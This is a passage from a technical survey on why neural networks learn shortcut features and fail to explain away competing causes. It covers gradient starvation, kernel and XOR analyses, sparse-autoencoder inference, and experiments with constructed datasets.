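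If the larger feature has the wrong sign in 5% of the examples, the only weights that fit every example are 0 on that feature and 1 on the core feature. Gradient descent reaches them because both weights are updated from the same error, but it does so slowly. After seven steps, the output is 0.92 on ordinary positive examples and −0.64 on positive examples where the larger feature is wrong. The output on these exceptions has the right sign only after about 65 steps. In this linear case, credit eventually returns to the core feature, so the shortcut's advantage is temporary.

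### Gradient starvation

Classifiers usually train with logistic loss, also called cross-entropy, instead of squared loss. The margin m of an example is its label times the output, so it is positive when the classifier is right. The loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the example pushes on the weights with strength 1 / (1 + eᵐ). This strength is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.018 at a margin of 4.

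Once a shortcut has given an example a margin of 4, that example's gradient is about 28 times weaker than at the start for every weight, including those of the core feature, which may not have begun to grow. Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Gradient Starvation* and analysed it for binary classification with cross-entropy loss, using a linear approximation of a wide network. They found that strengthening one feature can lower the trained network's response to another. As Hermann and colleagues point out, their measure of strength combines predictivity with availability, so the result alone does not distinguish a shortcut from a feature that predicts better.

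Exceptions, which the shortcut misclassifies, push harder on the core feature than ordinary examples do. An exception with a margin of −4 pushes with a strength of 0.982. In a set of 100 examples with 5 exceptions, the 95 ordinary examples would then push on the core feature with a total strength of 1.7, and the 5 exceptions with 4.9. How badly the core feature is starved of gradient therefore depends mostly on the number of exceptions.

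*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) calculated this dependence. Its lemmas assume a two-layer network trained with logistic loss, in which one part has learned the best rule that uses only the shortcut and the rest still outputs roughly zero. If the shortcut agrees with the label in a share p of the examples, this rule has a margin of log(p / (1 − p)). The shortcut's weight then stops growing because the gradients from ordinary and exceptional examples cancel. Both kinds of example still increase the core feature's weight, but the gradient is only 4p(1 − p) times what it would be without the correlation.

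| Shortcut agrees with the label in | Margin from the shortcut alone | Push on the core feature, relative to no correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of examples | 0 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.19 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.040 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 0.004 |

The slowdown is mild over a wide range of correlations and then becomes severe. Qiu and colleagues saw a similar threshold in simulations, where the time to learn the core feature changed little until the correlation was strong and then rose sharply. Starvation is complete only when the shortcut has no exceptions. With unlimited fresh data, their networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly even when the correlation was 99%.

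### Why a perfect core feature may still lose

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't Blame Dataset Shift!* that a few exceptions to the shortcut and longer training may not stop a model from relying on it, even if the core feature determines every label. Their argument starts from a known property of logistic loss. Once a linear classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its weights always reduces the loss further. As training continues, the direction of the weights approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, which has the largest possible margin on its worst training example for a given overall size of the weights.

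The maximum-margin classifier does not always favour a shortcut. In the example with features of size 3 and 1, a few exceptions are enough to make it ignore the larger feature completely. In the setting of Puli and colleagues, the inputs have a large shortcut and a perfect core feature but also many dimensions of noise, so the classifier can fit each exception using noise that no other example shares.

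A small case shows the effect. Let there be one exceptional photograph, which also contains a private detail of size 3, such as a watermark. The classifier needs a margin of at least 1 on every photograph, with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. The solution has these values for a positive example:

| | Weight | Contribution, ordinary photograph | Contribution, exceptional photograph |
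|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut (size 3) | 0.21 | +0.64 | −0.64 |
| Core feature (size 1) | 0.36 | +0.36 | +0.36 |
| Private detail (size 3) | 0.43 | 0 | +1.29 |
| Output | | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The squared weights add up to 0.36, compared with 1 if the classifier used only the core feature. The classifier is right on every training photograph, but on a new exception without the watermark, its output is 0.36 − 0.64 ≈ −0.29, which is wrong.

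The photograph that doesn't fit the shortcut should have lowered the credit the shortcut receives, but the network uses the watermark to account for it instead. The shortcut retains its credit because this third candidate removes the error that would have reduced it. The problem gets worse as networks grow larger relative to their training data, because exceptions become easier to memorise.

Puli and colleagues respond with losses that discourage large differences in margin between examples. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) report that features of the larger group can still dominate the decision boundary when such a method controls the margin. They conclude that the bias toward large margins is not the only major cause of shortcut learning.

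### Shortcuts as the fast directions of a kernel

Lim and colleagues work with the neural tangent kernel. When a network is very wide, each weight needs to change only slightly during training, and the output is then almost a linear function of the weights. The kernel k(x, x′) measures how much a small training step on input x′ changes the output on input x. It has eigenfunctions, which are patterns of output over the data that training can change without affecting one another, and each has an eigenvalue that sets its speed. Under squared loss, the share of the error that remains along pattern i after time t is

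e^(−η λᵢ t),

where η is the learning rate and λᵢ is the eigenvalue.

The linear example with 5% exceptions has two such patterns. The pattern with eigenvalue 9.83 consists mostly of the larger feature, with a little of the smaller one. The pattern with eigenvalue 0.17 gives the two features opposite signs. The network therefore learns what the features have in common about 56 times faster than it learns which one to rely on.

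Lim and colleagues prove a more general version for an infinitely wide linear network. Their data form round clusters, such as a large cluster of cows on grass and a small one of cows on beaches. Each eigenvalue is the average variance within the clusters plus a term that grows with a cluster's share of the data and its distance from the origin. Patterns that point towards large clusters therefore have large eigenvalues, and training learns them first. Shortcuts correspond to the top eigenfunctions when they come from such an imbalance in group sizes. Lim and colleagues also compute kernel features for a small nonlinear image network and find that those with large eigenvalues respond to backgrounds and to patches added to the images.

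Their second result gives the network's weights after training with squared loss. If the cluster means are at right angles to each other and have length 1, the weight on a cluster's direction is its share of the data divided by the sum of that share and the average variance. With shares of 45% and 5% and a variance of 0.5, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09. With a variance of 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.83, so the imbalance is much smaller when the clusters are tight. These weights minimise the average loss for a linear rule. The remaining difference therefore comes from the data, the loss and the restriction to linear rules, and a slower or more careful search would not remove it.

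Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition for which feature a network learns first. Their theorem uses the kernel approximation and data in which each feature has a strength, and it covers only an initial period of training. If a share α of the examples fits the spurious correlation, and the shortcut's strength times (2α − 1) exceeds the core feature's strength, then the expected margin in this period is positive on examples that fit the correlation and negative on exceptions. The shortcut needs to be more than 1.11 times as strong as the core feature at α = 0.95, and more than five times as strong at α = 0.6.

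### What one nonlinear layer adds

Hermann and colleagues used the same kernel to ask whether a network's architecture matters. Their theorems assume a wide two-layer network and two classes, with targets 0 and 1, whose features follow normal distributions with small variance. The analysis uses the kernel's eigenfunctions instead of following a training run. The researchers slightly change the scale of one feature and measure how the pattern of the network's predictions changes. They call a network biased if it is more sensitive to the scale of the more available feature.

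For a linear network, the difference in sensitivity is always zero. For a network with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, it is not. If a₁ and a₂ are the scales of the features, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the distances of the class averages from the boundary, which increase with predictivity, the direction of the bias is the sign of

(a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²) × (a₁ − a₂).

When two features are equally predictive but differ in scale, the bias always favours the more available one, which has the larger scale. Availability can also outweigh predictivity. If a shortcut is right 85% of the time (μ = 1.04) and a core feature is right 90% of the time (μ = 1.28), the bias favours the shortcut once its scale is more than about 1.24 times that of the core feature.

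The result for linear networks is compatible with the 90/10 example, in which a linear network gave the larger feature most of the credit. Under these assumptions, a linear network's kernel has only one eigenfunction with a non-zero eigenvalue. Rescaling a feature as Hermann and colleagues do changes how strongly the network expresses this eigenfunction but cannot change the eigenfunction itself, so their measure gives zero. The eigenfunction still weights each feature by its scale. A ReLU network's kernel has a second eigenfunction, and rescaling a feature changes the mixture of the two.

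Linear models were also relatively unbiased in the experiments. The features were not exact copies of each other, so a single best linear rule existed and training could reach it whatever the scales. The theorem for ReLU networks relies on a quadratic approximation of the kernel, and the bias first appears in the ninth derivative of the measure. This determines the direction of the bias for small changes of scale, but gives little idea of how large it would be in a trained network.

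### A shortcut that is simpler in form

Researchers often describe all these results as simplicity bias, the tendency of a training procedure to learn simple or dominant features first, sometimes exclusively. They disagree on what makes a feature simple, which can mean that it has a large scale, a large eigenvalue, or little noise. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures simplicity by the number of straight segments a boundary needs to separate the classes. Qiu and colleagues measure it by how long gradient-based training takes to learn the feature. The claim that networks learn simple features first is informative only if simplicity is defined independently of which feature the network ended up using.

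LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, meet this requirement with two features of the same size but different form. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label by itself, so the network has to learn their product. The third number, the shortcut, equals the label in all but a small fraction λ of the examples, so a linear rule can use it directly. The remaining d − 3 numbers are random.

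The network has two layers with ReLU units. Stochastic gradient descent trains both layers together on logistic loss, computing each step from a fresh random batch of examples. Earlier proofs of this kind often assumed that the layers were trained one at a time, or replaced the network with a linear approximation. LaBonte and Muthukumar track four parts of each unit's input weights: the signal, which helps with XOR; an opposing part; the shortcut; and everything else. Training goes through three phases, whose lengths depend on d, on the learning rate η and on the initial size of the weights θ.

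| Phase | Approximate number of steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ia | √(log d / d) / η | In every unit, the shortcut weight takes the same sign as the unit's output weight |
| Ib | (log log d) / η | The shortcut weight grows exponentially and comes to dominate the output |
| II | (log d / log log d + log(1/θ)) / η | The shortcut grows more slowly, and the signal hardly grows |

A unit's shortcut weight and output weight reinforce each other only if they have the same sign. If their signs differ at the start of training, the shortcut weight changes sign within a few steps. From then on, the shortcut weight grows in proportion to its current size.

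The signal also grows in proportion to its size in phase Ib, and nothing suppresses it yet. But its extra push at the start is smaller by a factor of about √d, which is 100 for inputs of 10,000 numbers. This is because a ReLU unit is linear on either side of its bend at zero, and a linear function of the first two numbers carries no information about their product. The signal therefore gets a push only from inputs that put the unit so close to its bend that the first two numbers can move it across. Such inputs are rare when thousands of random numbers also feed into the unit.

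In phase II the shortcut begins to inhibit the signal in two ways. The margin on ordinary examples is now large, so they contribute only small gradients to any weight, an effect called gradient starvation. The shortcut's contribution also moves each unit away from the bend in its activation function, so even fewer inputs can carry the signal. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that both effects make the signal's growth exponentially small in the square of the shortcut weight.

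They prove that, with high probability, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on exceptions as d grows. This happens even with at least as many examples as a similar network needs to learn XOR when there is no shortcut. The result is the clearest proof of crowding out, because the network had enough data to learn the core feature.

The proof of phase II requires λ, the share of exceptions, to shrink faster than 1 / log d as the number of inputs d grows. If λ is constant instead, the shortcut stops growing at a margin of log((1 − λ) / λ), which Qiu and colleagues also derived, and the signal can then catch up. LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate how long this takes in a simplified model with a single unit, once the shortcut has settled. With a learning rate of 0.05 and an initial signal of 0.01, their formula gives about 250 steps if 10% of examples are exceptions, 1,200 if 1%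 are, and 8,100 if 0.1% are. These figures show a trend and do not predict how long a real run would take. In a simulation of the full network with 100 inputs and 10% exceptions, the signal stayed heavily suppressed. With a larger share of exceptions, several units learned it after about 500 steps.

### Overlapping phases and lasting shortcuts

Whether a network learns the shortcut first and the core feature in a separate, later phase depends on how different the two features are. Qiu and colleagues compared two kinds of feature made from +1s and −1s. A parity feature is the product of several inputs, and the network makes no visible progress until it finds all of them. A staircase feature is the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on, so each term the network learns helps it find the next. With a parity of 4 inputs as the shortcut and one of 10 as the core feature, the network learned the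 two in separate phases. With staircases of 7 and 14 inputs, it learned both at the same time.

This matters for methods that stop training early and treat the examples the network still gets wrong as the exceptions. In the staircase case, the overlap between these examples and the true exceptions never reached 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature slowed the network's learning of the core feature.

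Qiu and colleagues also found that different units learned the two features, and that strongly correlated shortcuts remained after the core feature had been learned. Their loss function explains why the shortcuts remain. If the core feature contributes a margin c and the shortcut a margin s, examples where the shortcut is right have a margin of c + s, and exceptions have a margin of c − s. If the shortcut is right in 95% of examples and c is 0, the loss is lowest at s = 2.94. As c grows, the best s falls only to about 1.47, half its original value. By then the exceptions are classified correctly, so the training data provide little pressure to reduce s further. The remaining reliance on the shortcut does no harm until something weakens the core feature, as when a cow is partly hidden.

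### Features with no correlation to explain away

*Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a failure that the accounts so far do not cover. In its analysis, a two-layer ReLU network trained by stochastic gradient descent learns background features that are statistically independent of the label, even though the data also contain core features that determine it.

The cause is again the bend in the ReLU. Suppose there are equal numbers of photographs with and without cows, and brightness has the same positive average in both groups. In a linear unit, photographs with cows push the brightness weight up, the others push it down, and the two cancel. A ReLU unit that has begun to detect cows is active on nearly all the photographs with cows but on only some of the others, say one in five. Photographs that leave the unit inactive don't change its weights, so the upward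 push is about five times the downward one. The brightness weight therefore grows even though brightness doesn't help predict whether a photograph contains a cow.

A change in brightness can then cause the classifier to make errors after deployment. The training data contained no spurious correlation to remove, and evidence about a rival feature would not prevent the errors either. Some failures that look like shortcut learning may therefore be unrelated to a failure to explain away.

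### Whether batch size changes the outcome

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, claim that which feature a network relies on can depend on whether each training step uses every example (full-batch) or a small random group (mini-batch). They assume a fully connected ReLU network with squared loss that already contains separate subnetworks for the shortcut and the core feature. In their model, each training example is a player in a game, and its strategy is to train mainly one of these subnetworks. A strategy spreads if it reduced the loss more in the previous round, and a few examples switch at random.

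This game is stable when all examples use the core strategy and also when all use the shortcut strategy. The core strategy has a higher payoff if everyone adopts it, but the shortcut strategy is safer while most others use it. With full batches, an example's payoff depends on the average of the whole population, and in the long run all examples adopt the shortcut strategy. With mini-batches, some batches happen to contain many examples that use the core strategy. These examples get high payoffs, and their strategy spreads to the rest of the population, provided that the dataset is large and the shortcut subnetwork has had enough training relative to the core one.

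The theorems depend heavily on this set-up, including the assumption of separate subnetworks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their random grouping does not correspond exactly to real mini-batches. They also trained networks on coloured digits, with a colour that usually matched the label. Accuracy on test data with the same correlation was 97.10% with full batches and 98.06% with batches of 128. Colour alone would have given about 90%, so both networks also used the shape of the digits, and the difference of one percentage point does not measure reliance on colour. A direct score of shortcut bias is more relevant, and it fell as batches became smaller.

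LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that mini-batch training settles on the shortcut, but their proof does not refute the claim because it does not cover small, noisy batches. It requires batches larger than d × (log d)⁶ / θ², so large that random differences between them hardly matter and training behaves almost as if every step used all the data.

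## Theory and tests: networks that infer hidden causes

A network can also fail to explain away when it infers which features an input contains, before any label is involved. Many networks represent an input as a sum of learned features, each multiplied by the activity of one hidden unit. If two features are similar, an input that contains one also partly matches the other. The two features are then competing explanations of the input, like the truck and the earthquake that could each make the house jump.

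### Two features that overlap

In this example, each feature is an arrow of length 1. The overlap of two features is their dot product, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The first feature is (1, 0) and the second is (0.8, 0.6), so their overlap is 0.8. The input equals the first feature.

One feedforward pass compares the input with each feature separately and sets the two units' activities to 1 and 0.8. The second activity is wrong because the first feature accounts for the whole input. Adding the features, weighted by these activities, gives (1.64, 0.48) instead of the input (1, 0). If the network first subtracts the part of the input that the first feature accounts for, nothing remains for the second, and the second unit's activity falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.

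Sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced in the 1990s, derives this subtraction from a loss. It looks for activities a that rebuild the input x from only a few features by minimising

½ × ‖x − Da‖² + λ × (sum of the activities),

where the columns of D are the features, no activity may be negative, and λ is a penalty on activity. Each step of gradient descent changes the activities in proportion to

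Dᵀx − DᵀDa − λ.

The first term is the feedforward pass. The diagonal entries of DᵀD are 1 because every feature has length 1, and the off-diagonal entries are the overlaps. For unit i, the change is therefore proportional to

(overlap of feature i with the input) − aᵢ − Σ (overlap of features i and j) × aⱼ − λ,

where the sum runs over all the other units j. Each active unit inhibits the others in proportion to its own activity and to the overlap between their features. This is called lateral inhibition, and the strengths of the inhibitory connections are exactly the overlaps. A network does not have to store these connections, because comparing every feature with the residual, x − Da, has the same effect.

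With a step size of 0.5 and a λ of 0.1, the second unit rises to 0.35 on the first step, then declines and reaches 0 after 21 steps. The first unit settles at 0.9 instead of 1 because of the penalty. Separation takes longer when features overlap more, which is also when it is most needed. With an overlap of 0.95, the second unit would need about 90 steps to reach 0.

Inhibition can leave more than one unit active. If the input is the sum of both features, the feedforward pass gives 1.8 for each unit. Without the penalty, inhibition lowers both to the correct value of 1.

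### Overlap is different from covariance

The overlap matrix DᵀD describes the directions of the features and can differ completely from the covariance of their activities across a dataset, which describes which features occur together. A husky feature and a wolf feature may overlap strongly but rarely be active for the same photograph. A cow feature and a grass feature may be at right angles but active together in most photographs of cows, and the inhibition between them would then be zero however strong their correlation.

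The recurrent connections in Dayan and Kakade's network came from the other kind of matrix, since they depended on which cues had appeared together. Lateral inhibition in sparse coding stops a network from counting the same part of one input twice, but it does not use evidence from other inputs about which feature predicts a label.

### Belief networks and factorized posteriors

Sparse coding returns one best set of activities, whereas a belief network with several causes should give a probability for every combination of those causes. Observing the data makes the causes dependent, so exact inference with 20 binary causes may have to compare more than a million combinations.

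Variational methods replace the true posterior with a simpler distribution. Many use a factorized distribution, which multiplies together a separate probability for each cause and so cannot represent any dependence between causes. In the example of the jumping house, such a distribution cannot give the truck alone and the earthquake alone a probability of almost one half each.

The usual variational objective measures how far the approximation diverges from the true posterior. If the approximation gives each cause a probability of one half, the divergence is 3.96 in natural-log units, because some of the weight falls on "both" and "neither". If it gives the truck hitting the house a probability of one and the earthquake a probability of zero, the divergence is 0.69. The method would therefore settle on one cause, although the data do not favour either cause over the other.

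A factorized posterior can still allow some competition between causes. When a method updates the estimate for each cause in turn, given its current estimates for the others, a higher estimate for the earthquake lowers the one for the truck. But the factorized posterior loses the information that exactly one of them happened. An encoder that computes all the estimates in a single pass has no such updates, so any competition must come from its weights.

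### How deep belief networks avoid the problem

In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) removed the need for explaining away instead of approximating it. They used a "complementary prior", which correlates the causes in advance so that this correlation exactly cancels the dependence that the data create. In the house example, the jump makes "exactly one cause" much more likely relative to "both" and "neither". A complementary prior would favour "both" and "neither" by the same factor, so the causes would be independent given the jump, and one pass could infer each separately.

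A belief network with infinitely many layers that share the same weights has such a prior. It is equivalent to a restricted Boltzmann machine, a two-layer network that is a product of experts and so needs no explaining away at inference. However, according to *Relationship to causal generative models*, its hidden states are dependent before any data are observed. Generating an example therefore takes many rounds of sampling.

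Hinton and his co-authors trained one such machine on the data, fixed its weights, and used its hidden activities as the data for the next machine. When the layers have different weights, the cancellation is no longer exact, so single-pass inference becomes an approximation. A final training stage therefore adjusts the inference and generation weights separately. A network with three hidden layers misclassified 1.25% of the test images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. This is evidence that a deep network can be useful without explaining away at inference.

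### What a single pass cannot infer

The same problem arises again in work on the internal activity of language models. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so some features must overlap. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover these features. Its encoder computes the activity of each unit in one pass, usually with a weighted sum and a threshold, and its decoder adds up the corresponding features to rebuild the model's activation. Researchers then treat the active units as a description of what the model represents. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) points out that if the activities are wrong, this description is wrong too, even if the reconstruction is accurate.

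A single pass is sometimes enough, because the encoder's weights can differ from the features. In the two-feature example, the second unit could take only the vertical coordinate, multiplied by 5/3. Its output would then be 0 for the first feature and 1 for the second, without inhibition. This works because there are as many dimensions as features.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a sparse autoencoder's encoder cannot always recover the optimal sparse code when features outnumber input dimensions. The amortisation gap is the difference between the best code the encoder can produce and the optimal one. Suppose an encoder is right for each feature alone and for each pair. When only one feature is present, every other unit's weighted sum must be zero or negative. When two are present, their units'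 weighted sums must equal the true activities, and since the sums add linearly, neither feature can contribute to the other's unit. Each unit's sum would therefore depend only on its own feature, which requires as many independent directions as there are features, but the input has fewer.

The theorem covers exact recovery of every possible sparse code. It is consistent with earlier results showing that a one-pass encoder close to the true features can recover most randomly drawn codes. The size of the gap in practice therefore has to be measured experimentally.

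O'Neill and colleagues compared methods of inferring feature activities on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active at a time. They scored each method by the average correlation between the true and inferred activities. When the true features were known, an encoder with an extra hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the standard one, and optimising the activities separately for each input scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the features, sparse coding scored more than 10% higher than the others. In a larger test, with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, the encoders learned from known codes, and the gap between the standard encoder and those with a hidden layer was slightly larger.

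They then trained three encoders on GPT-2 Small, using 406 million tokens of text, with 16,896 learned features for activations of 768 dimensions. For each of 500 features per encoder, one copy of GPT-4o wrote an explanation and another used it to predict when the feature would be active. They measured interpretability as the median accuracy of these predictions, using an F1 score between 0 and 1.

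| Encoder | Reconstruction error | Active features per token | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.061 | 35.7 | About 0.6 |
| One hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding, 100 steps | 0.070 | 18.6 | About 0.6 |

Only the sparse-coding method has explicit competition between features, but it was no more interpretable than the single pass. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that they trained it poorly. The encoder with a hidden layer did much better, but they could not identify why, so its advantage is not clear evidence for explaining away. Their artificial features were also uncorrelated, unlike most features of natural text.

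### Encoders that subtract as they go

Matching pursuit performs the subtraction explicitly. It picks the feature that best matches the input, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats the search on what is left. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa and colleagues (2025) built a sparse autoencoder whose encoder works this way.

They tested it on 20 artificial features in 20 dimensions, arranged as a tree with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. A child could be active only with its parent, and never with a sibling. Features on the same level, including siblings, had an overlap of 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, while parents and children were at right angles and so did not overlap.

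With overlaps of 0 and 0.3, matching pursuit recovered the features and their activities perfectly. At 0.6 it recovered the overlaps only in part, and at 0.9 every method did badly. Two standard autoencoders mixed parents into their children at every overlap up to 0.6, including 0. At an overlap of 0, all the features are at right angles and a single pass can infer them exactly, so the encoder's form cannot be the cause of the mixing. The training objective is a more likely cause. The comparison somewhat favours matching pursuit, because its encoder ran until little of the input remained, while the others had to match a fixed average number of active features.

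On activations from four image models, matching pursuit explained more of the variance than standard autoencoders did with the same number of active features. Its learned features overlapped more overall, but the ones it activated together overlapped less. Costa and colleagues found the same pattern in a four-layer language model trained on simple stories. Competition should produce this pattern, because similar features can coexist in the dictionary if only one of them responds to a given input.

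Matching pursuit is greedy, however. If the input is the sum of the two features in the example above, the first step gives one of them an activity of 1.8 and the second step gives the other 0.36, although both should be 1. The first feature's activity stays too high and the second's too low until further steps correct them.

Two studies from 2026 disagree about how much a better encoder helps. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested autoencoders on large artificial datasets with correlated, hierarchical and overlapping features. Matching-pursuit encoders improved reconstruction by exploiting noise from the overlaps, without learning the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that more expressive encoders can easily overfit. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) tests a recurrent encoder with lateral interactions on the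 same benchmark. Without these interactions, the encoder recovered fewer of the true features as their overlap increased. The paper also compares the encoder with exact inference and the best single-pass encoder on the sprinkler and wet pavement problem, and attributes the recurrent encoder's ability to explain away to its recurrent term. Recovery of the true features is a better test than reconstruction, since an encoder can reconstruct its input well with the wrong features.

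### Absorption and hedging

Correlated features also cause feature absorption, an error in which a specific unit keeps a more general one from responding. For example, a unit for US cities may fail to respond to "New York" because a separate New York unit responds instead. This resembles explaining away, but it is a mistake because New York is a US city, so both units should be active.

The autoencoder builds the general feature into the specific one because doing so lowers its sparsity penalty. If both features have an activity of 1 and are at right angles, their activities add up to 2, but a single unit whose feature points halfway between them can rebuild the same input with an activity of 1.41. Exact inference with the original features would not remove this incentive.

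Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, describe the second error, which occurs when an autoencoder has too few units. They trained a single unit on two features at right angles. The first feature was active in 25% of inputs. When the second was independent of it, the unit learned only the first. When the second was active only alongside the first, in 20% of those cases, the unit mixed in the second feature at about a quarter of the first one's strength. When the features were negatively correlated, the unit mixed in a negative amount of the second.

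The covariance of the activities explains this pattern. With one unit and a free bias, squared error is lowest when the unit represents the direction in which the inputs vary most, the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix. For the probabilities in the second case, this direction contains the second feature at 0.25 times the strength of the first, close to what the unit learned. Lateral inhibition based on overlaps would not have prevented the mixing, because the overlap was zero.

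To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2b, added 64 units and continued training. If the old units had contained parts of other features, those parts should move to the new units. The effect was much larger in autoencoders with 4,096 units or fewer, but it was still present with 65,536. Widening an autoencoder reduces hedging but makes absorption worse.

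### Cost, and whether better inference reduces shortcuts

Better inference takes more computation. Sparse coding on GPT-2 needed 100 steps for each batch. Matching pursuit compares the residual with the whole dictionary once for every feature it selects, so with 100 active features, as in the test on simple stories, it makes 100 comparisons instead of one. A hidden layer takes less computation to run than either method, but more to train than the standard encoder.

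Sparse autoencoders can reduce a classifier's reliance on shortcuts, but the clearest example works by removing units, not by improving inference. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) trained a one-pass autoencoder on the last hidden layer of image classifiers. They used labelled images to find the 1% of the autoencoder's units most strongly correlated with the shortcut, set those units to zero, and passed the reconstruction to the unchanged final layer. In the ISIC skin images, the shortcut is a coloured bandage, which appears in half of the benign examples but only 0.5% of the malignant ones. In the Waterbirds images, it is the background, which matches the type of bird in 95% of the training examples.

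The table gives worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the classifier does worst, with 25 labelled images per group. The last column shows a rival method that retrains the final layer.

| Images and network | Original | Units set to zero | Final layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, AlexNet | 38.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% |
| ISIC, ResNet50 | 33.5% | 74.9% | 20.6% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 41.2% | 58.4% |
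| Waterbirds, ResNet50 | 67.9% | 83.3% | 78.4% |

People specified which property was the shortcut, so the improvement did not come from the network explaining anything away. Chanin and colleagues also report a score for removing spurious concepts, but they compare training objectives, not methods of inference. None of these studies compares the same classifier's worst-group accuracy with one-pass codes and with iterative codes.

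Better inference could help in one situation, when a unit responds to an object that is absent. Suppose the features for cow and grass overlap by 0.3. If the encoder only compares the input with each feature, an empty meadow activates the cow unit at 0.3, and setting the grass unit to zero leaves this false evidence in place. Lateral inhibition would remove it. But in a photograph of a cow on grass, exact inference correctly activates both features, and the classifier's weights still determine how much the grass counts.

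## Experiments with datasets built to contain two valid cues

To find out which of two features a network uses, researchers train it on a dataset in which both predict the label, then test it on items that separate them. In a conflict test, the features predict different labels, as in a photograph of a cow on a beach. In a removal test, one feature is missing, as in a photograph of a cow against plain grey. In decoding, researchers instead freeze the network, record the activity of a hidden layer, and train a small classifier to predict one feature from that activity.

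A network can fail the conflict test and pass the removal test if it has learned the core feature but gives the shortcut more weight. Decoding can succeed even when the network fails both tests, because a layer may carry information that the output doesn't use.

Researchers who build a dataset decide how often each feature matches the label. They can change only that rate, train again, and attribute the difference in behaviour to the change. Collected photographs rarely allow this because their features vary together in unknown ways. But because researchers choose how often the cues conflict in a constructed dataset, experiments with these datasets can't show how often shortcuts and core features compete in ordinary training data.

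### An easy feature against a more reliable one

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) built two sets of images and one set of binary inputs. The Trifeature set has 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. In the Navon set, small copies of one letter make up a large version of another, so the large letter is the shape and the small one is the texture. They trained the image networks AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify images by one of these features, and used linear decoders to read all of the features from the upper layers.

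Even an untrained network with random weights preserves much of its input, so decoding accuracy in trained networks should be compared with that baseline. The decoders identified either letter in the Navon images more than 60% of the time from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, against 4.3% by chance. In the Trifeature images, colour was the easiest feature to decode from untrained networks, followed by shape and then texture. Training a network to classify one feature made that feature easier to decode, unless decoding accuracy was already at the ceiling. Accuracy for the other features fell but stayed above chance.

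Hermann and Lampinen then made two features fully redundant, so that, for example, every triangle was red. When shape and colour both predicted the label, colour was almost perfectly decodable after training, but shape was much less so. In two of AlexNet's layers, shape was even harder to decode than before training. This is a strong form of overshadowing, because training partly erased a cue that predicted every label. When shape and texture were redundant, shape was easier to decode after training. In each pair, the feature that was easier to decode after training had also been easier to decode from the untrained network.

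In another series, one feature predicted the label perfectly and a second matched the label to varying degrees. Training generally made the second feature harder to decode, by about the same amount whether its correlation with the label was zero or moderate. Explaining away would produce the same result, because once the perfect feature accounts for every label, a correlated feature adds no more information than an irrelevant one. Gradient descent can also produce this result without storing covariance, as the delta rule does when paired and single trials alternate. However, when the second feature matched the label in 90% of images, it became slightly easier to decode than before training.

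Hermann and Lampinen used the binary inputs to test which feature a network relies on when neither is perfect. Each input had 32 digits, sixteen for an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract and sixteen for a hard one that requires an exclusive-or. The hard feature matched the label in 90% of cases, while the rate for the easy feature varied from 50% to 100%. They trained a five-layer network on 256 examples and measured its reliance on each feature with items in which the other feature carried no information.

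When the easy feature was uninformative, the network relied on the hard one, which shows that it could learn the hard feature from 256 examples. As the easy feature became more predictive, the network switched to it too early, and already relied on it more when it was right only 80% of the time. The hard feature was right 90% of the time, so if the two err independently, the best rule follows the hard one whenever they disagree. Only the easy feature's predictivity changed, so this is a clear experimental case of crowding out.

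The hard feature was also missing from the final hidden layer. Decoders could recover it reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear decoders did little better than linear ones. Individual input digits could still be decoded with about 80% accuracy, so the layer retained information about the components of the hard feature but not about their combination.

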